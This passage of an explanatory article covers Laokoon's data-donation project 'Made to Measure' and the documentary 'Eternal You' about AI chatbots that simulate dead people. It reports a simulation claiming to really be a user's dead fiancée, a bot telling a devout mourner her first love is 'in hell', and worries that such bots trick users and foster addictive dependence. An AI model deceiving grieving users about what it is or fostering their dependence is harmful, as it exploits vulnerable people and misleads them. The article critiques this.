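For *Made to Measure*, Laokoon asked people across Europe to request their personal data from online platforms and donate it anonymously. European Union law requires companies to provide this data on request. The distributor Film Platform says more than 100 people responded in summer 2020, while PACT Zollverein dates the call to that autumn. The group chose one data set, covering five years in the life of an Austrian woman in her thirties, and used only what Google had stored about her.

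Sources differ on the size of the data set. Information is Beautiful Awards' *Made to Measure*, which describes the work of the design company Studio NAND, mentions more than 50,000 searches and site visits. Film Platform reports over 100,000 data points but also counts locations and videos, so both figures may be right. Studio NAND built a tool for the team to look for patterns in the data.

In the earliest data the woman was looking for ways to improve her body and win recognition. She saw advertisements for food supplements, diets and fitness courses, and clicked on them. Her interest grew and, as Terrasse told Esposito, became obsessive at times. Laokoon recognised the pattern of an eating disorder, which had been part of her life. Later she began searching for a new career and training courses, but the recommendations were still based on her old, more profitable habits.

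Kulturstiftung des Bundes' *Made to Measure* explains the business behind this. Automated auctions sell a user's attention to the highest bidder, and advertisers want to reach people when they are most receptive, which is often when they are insecure or disoriented. Terrasse saw the woman's case as confirmation that the algorithm had an enormous influence on her life. One case cannot show that, because somebody who is developing an eating disorder will probably search for diets more and more often even without advertising, and nobody can know what this woman would have done if she had never seen the ads. There is much better evidence that the data revealed her illness than that Google made it worse.

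Esposito did not want to blame only the companies, since people tend to repeat themselves and leave behind data that show it. She was more worried about insurance, which works because nobody knows who will fall ill. She asked who would still want to share the cost of treating someone's eating disorder if an insurer could infer it from that person's searches.

### The double and the original

Laokoon then recreated the five years on the main stage of PACT Zollverein and filmed the result. The actor Nathalie Köbli, who had never seen the woman, played her through separations, moves, daily routines, low points and new beginnings. A search history contains words and times but no gestures or tone of voice, so Köbli and the directors had to invent those.

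Several months later the woman met her double. She told the group what she thought of the reconstruction and gave her own version of the events. Terrasse described the experience as extremely emotional for everyone involved. She said the data had shown many things with surprising accuracy, above all how the woman's interests and values changed, but that every life is more complex than the model. She did not say how many details were right and how many were wrong. The project therefore shows that strangers can learn very private things from a search history, but not how much they would get wrong about a person.

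The woman hardly changed her behaviour online afterwards, but she now wondered how Laokoon would interpret her searches. She had recently asked Google how to become a nun, which someone who had only the data might have taken as a sign of a religious awakening.

She had consented to Google's terms and later to the experiment, but Terrasse doubted that she could have guessed either time that five years of searches would reveal an eating disorder. Laokoon drew the same kind of conclusion from her data as the companies it criticises, but unlike them it kept her anonymous and let her respond.

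### Website, film and reception

The project opened on 29 August 2021 as an interactive website and a television documentary, which the broadcaster WDR showed on 1 September. On the website, visitors search the woman's Google history for answers to a narrator's questions. Meanwhile, the site records their device, their answers and how quickly they respond, without telling them. At the climax it shows them a profile of themselves. This is the most convincing part of the design, because visitors know themselves well enough to check the result.

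The 52-minute film adds interviews with, among others, the former Google engineer Guillaume Chaslot, the psychologist Sandra Matz and the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, according to the University of Navarra's *Made to Measure*. Laokoon developed the project with the Kulturstiftung des Bundes, Germany's federal cultural foundation. The co-producers were the broadcasters WDR, rbb and SRG SSR, the company Docmine and the media freedom representative of the OSCE, a European security organisation.

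Vienna Design Week reports that *Made to Measure* won an Information is Beautiful Award and was nominated for the Prix Europa, but mistakenly calls it a "play about digital immortality". The Kulturstiftung describes it as a cross between data experiment, play, artistic foray and journalistic investigation, and its subject is advertising. The woman is alive, and nobody intends to preserve her digitally. The festival may have confused the work with the book or *Keine Menschenseele*.

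PACT Zollverein's press release *Datenspender:innen gesucht* (2021) quotes praise from Der Spiegel ("rousing") and Deutschlandfunk Kultur ("astonishing and creepy"). The second quote is awkward for Laokoon, which had wanted to weaken the belief in all-knowing algorithms. A viewer who comes away thinking that Google knows everything about her holds that belief more strongly than before.

The group returned to this problem in the lecture performance "Before my very I", a follow-up at PACT on 30 and 31 October 2021. The performance was about how much truth there is in algorithmic prediction, and how far the mere myth of it changes people's behaviour. New volunteers donated their Google data, and the artists learned who they were only when the volunteers joined them on stage.

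## Eternal You: the film on AI simulations of the dead, and the work since

*Eternal You*, Block and Riesewieck's second documentary for the cinema, follows bereaved people who try AI simulations of the dead, and the founders who sell them. The people imitated cannot answer for themselves, unlike the volunteers in "Before my very I", who could walk on stage and do so. The 87-minute film premiered in January 2024 in the World Cinema Documentary Competition at Sundance.

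The two men had begun in 2018 with Eternime, the start-up that opens their book. In Science & Film's *Reanimating the Dead* (2024), Riesewieck said that about 30,000 people were on Eternime's waiting list, compared with 40,000 in the book, and that they had no way to check the number.

### Six years of changing plans

The film was first called *Eternal Me* and was about people who want to live on after their own deaths. Block explains in The Moveable Fest's *Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck on a Conversation with the Unknown* (2024) that the directors filmed one such person over a few years before deciding that the story was not enough for a whole film. Block came to find the bereaved more interesting, because their wish seemed less narcissistic and many viewers would recognise it. The directors then added the inventors, and later a group of experts to comment on both.

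The directors also spent months filming a young man with a rare brain infection who had ordered an avatar of himself. Doctors had given him a few months to live, and the directors planned to show his family meeting the avatar after his death. He recovered, no longer needed the avatar and left the project, as Block recalls in The Berliner's *Eternal You*.

Riesewieck wanted to be in the room when someone first heard a dead person's voice again. The directors needed the founders' cooperation for this, and some founders distrusted them because of *The Cleaners*. A former Google employee with a similar service never replied. Much of the footage dates from 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and Block says in Business Doc Europe's *Eternal You by Hans Block, Moritz Riesewieck* that he is proud they did not finish two years earlier. They were already colour-correcting the film when OpenAI's board dismissed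 its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. They worried about the captions giving his job title, but he returned to the job within days.

Two editors worked in parallel for more than half a year on hundreds of hours of material. Block and Riesewieck share the directing equally and also film, interview and edit together, so it makes little sense to credit either of them with a particular scene.

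### How Project December works

Project December is a website by Jason Rohrer, an American game developer. To simulate someone, a user first writes a description of that person, with details such as their name, character and relationship to the user. The software puts this description above the user's first message and sends both to a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. The model then writes a likely reply. When the user answers, the software sends the model the description and the conversation so far, and the model writes the next reply.

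What the user has typed is therefore the system's only information about the dead person. The humour and tenderness in its messages, and the patterns it follows to write like a girlfriend, come from the texts of strangers.

Riesewieck gave Wilkinson a more general explanation in *Ghosts in the machine*. He said that such systems find statistical patterns in a huge data set, then programmers adjust the systems and customers add personal data about the deceased, so it is no coincidence that much of what a bot writes fits the person. This is a fair account of services that work from years of messages, but when a service has only a short description, more of the resemblance must come from the reader. Block noticed this during filming, when he and Riesewieck sometimes sat behind users who were deeply moved by words on the screen, while the two filmmakers could find nothing special in them.

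Even a large archive has limits. The technology journalist Sara M. Watson, one of the film's experts, says that "digital breadcrumbs" of where people went and what they clicked alone give "a very limited understanding of who we are". Her objection also applies to the Google profile in *Made to Measure*.

### Joshua and Christi

Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, used Project December to write to Jessica, his dead fiancée. His story was already well known from Jason Fagone's 2021 *San Francisco Chronicle* article *The Jessica Simulation*, in which Barbeau asks the bot whether it is really her and it replies that of course it is. Barbeau knew he was writing to a program, but he wanted Jessica's company. According to beetz brothers film production's synopsis of *Eternal You*, he chats with her day and night and lets her take part in his everyday life.

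Christi Angel, a devout Christian, wanted only the reassurance that Cameroun, her first love, was doing well in heaven. When she asked an AI simulation of him where he was, the reply was "I am in hell."

A language model has no information about where Cameroun is. It was given a text in which someone asks a dead man where he is, and "hell" is one of the more likely continuations. Because of her faith, the answer was far more than a random error to Christi.

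Critics describe her reaction differently. BFI's *Eternal You* describes it as bizarre that she "sticks with the AI", while Cineuropa's *Eternal You* (2024) says the exchange shatters her trust. Both may be right, since someone who no longer trusts a bot can still want it to take back what it wrote. Christi had to pay again to ask further questions, though, as Christy Lemire points out in *Eternal You Documentary Film Review* (2025).

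A filter that blocked talk of hell would have spared Christi, but it would not have prevented Joshua's long nights, because he liked the answers he was getting.

### Who answers for what the bot writes?

Riesewieck told The Moveable Fest that Rohrer was convinced he bore no responsibility for the effects on his users. Block told Wilkinson that behind this was the techno-libertarian idea that engineers provide a tool and what people do with it is their own affair. Block could see how someone with that ideology would find it fair, but thought it "deeply cynical". Rohrer turned down an offer to see the film in advance, then came to the premiere and happily debated with the audience.

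Rohrer's position has some merit, since his customers are adults who know they are paying for a simulation, and some of them value it. But Christi could hardly have accepted the risk of an answer that neither she nor Rohrer could foresee.

Carl Öhman, a Swedish researcher who studies the digital afterlife industry, compares the bots to self-driving cars. Companies must make sure such a car doesn't kill people before they sell it, and he thinks companies selling the bots have the same kind of duty. The comparison isn't perfect, because everyone agrees on what a car crash is, while a sentence that terrifies one mourner may make another laugh. But it does justify testing a product on obvious questions, such as "Where are you?", before selling it to the bereaved.

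Rohrer says in the film that "the AI essentially has a mind of its own" and that there are "conscious entities lurking in there". A language model doesn't need such entities to continue a text. If he believes in them, he has more reason to supervise what they write to grieving people. In 2021 OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model he was using, demanded that he filter and monitor the conversations. He refused and lost access to the model.

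Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would object to the bots even if they never said anything frightening. She says they can trick people "into thinking there's a there there". The phrase comes from the writer Gertrude Stein, who returned to where she had grown up and found her home gone, as Experimental Game Cultures' *Ludic Method Tea* explains. For Turkle, a better product only makes the deception more complete. She also thinks an economy that boasts of "making new humans" as well as a new market diminishes people.

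Turkle's and Öhman's arguments both apply to the work of Mark Sagar, a New Zealand engineer with two Academy Awards for his work on film effects. He has modelled a virtual infant, "Baby X", on his own child, and believes that machines can reproduce human consciousness. Öhman replies that copying consciousness would require knowing how brains produce it, which nobody does. This is a good objection to Sagar's belief, but it does not settle whether simulations of the dead are harmful, because a bot can deceive a mourner without being conscious.

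The directors also looked for women among the founders and found almost none, though most of the users they met were women. Block wondered whether the men were compensating for being unable to give birth, but said he did not know. His other explanation, that men control most of the money in technology, is simpler and explains the same facts. He was wrong to call the founders "all white men", since the film includes Hyunsuk Lee of Vive Studios in Seoul.

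### Riesewieck's views, and Block's

When people asked Riesewieck early on what he thought of these services, he refused to answer. He told Science & Film that he and Block avoid taking a position too soon because they want to stay curious. At the start, though, neither wanted an avatar of himself after death, or of anyone he loved.

Riesewieck learned from meeting users why a person might want a simulation of someone who has died. Some never had the chance to say goodbye, and others are haunted by a question they never asked. "There is nothing against trying it out," he said. Jang Ji-sung, the Korean mother from the book, told the directors that the virtual meeting with her dead daughter had helped her, because their last real conversation had been an argument in hospital. But the meeting had also replaced her own dreams of the girl, which Riesewieck took as a sign of a subtler danger.

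He worries most that the conversation has no natural end. Each answer raises new questions and irritations, so users always feel provoked to go on. He thinks this can become addictive and draw people away from their real social lives. He told Cineuropa in *Hans Block, Moritz Riesewieck • Directors of Eternal You* (2024) that clear-thinking people who knew roughly how the software worked still fell for it once they were in the conversation.

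He summed this up by saying that the AI "knows how to trick you", which is careless wording for someone who warns against believing the industry's talk of human-like machines. He was more exact when he told Wilkinson that a system can be very good at pretending to have empathy without any consciousness, and that for some people this is enough, or at least better than being alone.

Riesewieck also asks who may use the data of the dead, and notes that companies hold most of it. This is broadly true of messages and search histories on large platforms, although relatives have some rights. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that parents could inherit access to their dead daughter's Facebook account. A service like Project December doesn't need such data, since anyone who remembers a person can describe them, so rules about data would not have stopped someone from simulating Cameroun.

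His political demand is that "we should not let developers decide what our society wants". He had sketched an institution for Facebook, but for simulations of the dead he doesn't say which body should decide or propose a specific rule, such as a time limit or a requirement that the person agreed while alive.

Block's views have shifted further towards the services. He told Science & Film that he had been "super skeptical" but was now "a bit more open to it, to be honest". He could imagine being in the users' position one day, and wanted a proper framework for the companies. Riesewieck says he understands people who try a simulation, but doesn't say he would use one.

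### Does talking to the dead make people dependent?

Block said in January 2024 that there were "no studies" of how such dialogues affect the living, and called them potentially one of the greatest human experiments of the time. He was nearly right about the lack of studies, though Xygkou and colleagues had published *The "Conversation" about Loss* in 2023, based on interviews with ten mourners who used chatbots. Some used them to simulate the dead person, and others as a listener or a friend. Ten interviews can show that people find such bots helpful, but not how often the bots do harm.

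Research has grown since then. A workshop announcement by LMU Munich describes a fast-growing field and lists projects such as Ethics, Law and Security of Digital Afterlife. Much of this work concerns law, culture and economics, while Riesewieck's worry is about psychology.

The best large test of that worry used an ordinary chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, which is the pattern Riesewieck fears. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. They also weren't talking to simulations of the dead. Talking to a simulated dead fiancée could make the attachment stronger, or could make people stop sooner because the imitation hurts.

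His claim that these conversations can become addictive is therefore plausible, but the film shows too few users to establish it. Researchers would have to follow mourners with and without such bots for many months to test this. The commercial incentive is easier to see because, whatever its founder intended, a company that charges for further conversation earns more when a user cannot stop.

### Reviews

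The BFI's reviewer praises the film as "elegantly paced" and as a sensitive exposé of a cynical attempt to create another source of income for big technology companies. The reviewer's only reservation is that the directors could have given more weight to people who think AI gets in the way of grieving. This is a serious omission, because viewers most need help judging whether it does, and Turkle and Öhman speak mainly about deception and responsibility.

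Cineuropa's reviewer is less enthusiastic and compares the film to a magazine feature transposed into pictures. The reviewer finds it rigorous and informative but not truly immersive. Each founder gets a segment in which he explains his product, and then his customers describe their experiences with it. The complaint about form is fair, since the directors gave up a single central character in favour of a survey of founders, users and experts.

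Critics disagree on whether the film takes sides. The BFI reviewer sees it as a committed argument against the excesses of generative AI, while Lemire, who also liked the film, thinks it stays neutral. Riesewieck had hoped to unsettle viewers who arrive with a firm opinion, so he might be pleased with both readings. Lemire also faults the directors for leaving out what the services cost. Project December has charged about ten dollars for a limited-length conversation. Viewers who know this can see that almost anyone can afford the service, and that the business depends on having many customers or returning ones.

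### Prizes, talks and the web project

*Eternal You* reached German cinemas in June 2024 and had played at more than 35 festivals by early 2025. It won the Bavarian Film Award for best documentary and, on 17 February 2025, the Cinema for Peace Dove in the category Global Health, Technology, and Human Enhancement. The producers' own announcement, *ETERNAL YOU by Hans Block & Moritz Riesewieck wins the Cinema for Peace Dove 2025* (beetz brothers film production, 2025), is the source for both awards and also lists a best director award from the Global Science Film Festival.

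Both directors have also given talks on their own. Riesewieck spoke at Experimental Game Cultures, a department of Vienna's University of Applied Arts, about the peculiar presence of the dead as digital "revenants" and what the bereaved hope to gain from talking to them. Block gave a talk in Berlin in January 2026 about replaced actors and imitated identities, advertised in visitBerlin's *When artificial intelligence replaces us*.

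The material also became a website, eternalyou.online. The Swiss company Docmine produced it, Block and Riesewieck directed it, and Patrick M. Müller was creative director. It combines film, cartoons and short videos with illustrated stories that unfold as the reader scrolls. In 2025 the website won the special prize for artificial intelligence at the Grimme Online Award, a German prize for online journalism and culture. According to Grimme-Institut's *Grimme Online Award 2025* (2025), the prize went to the whole team. The jury praised the international research, the clear but never polemical stance, and the interactive design, which forces readers to take a position of their own.
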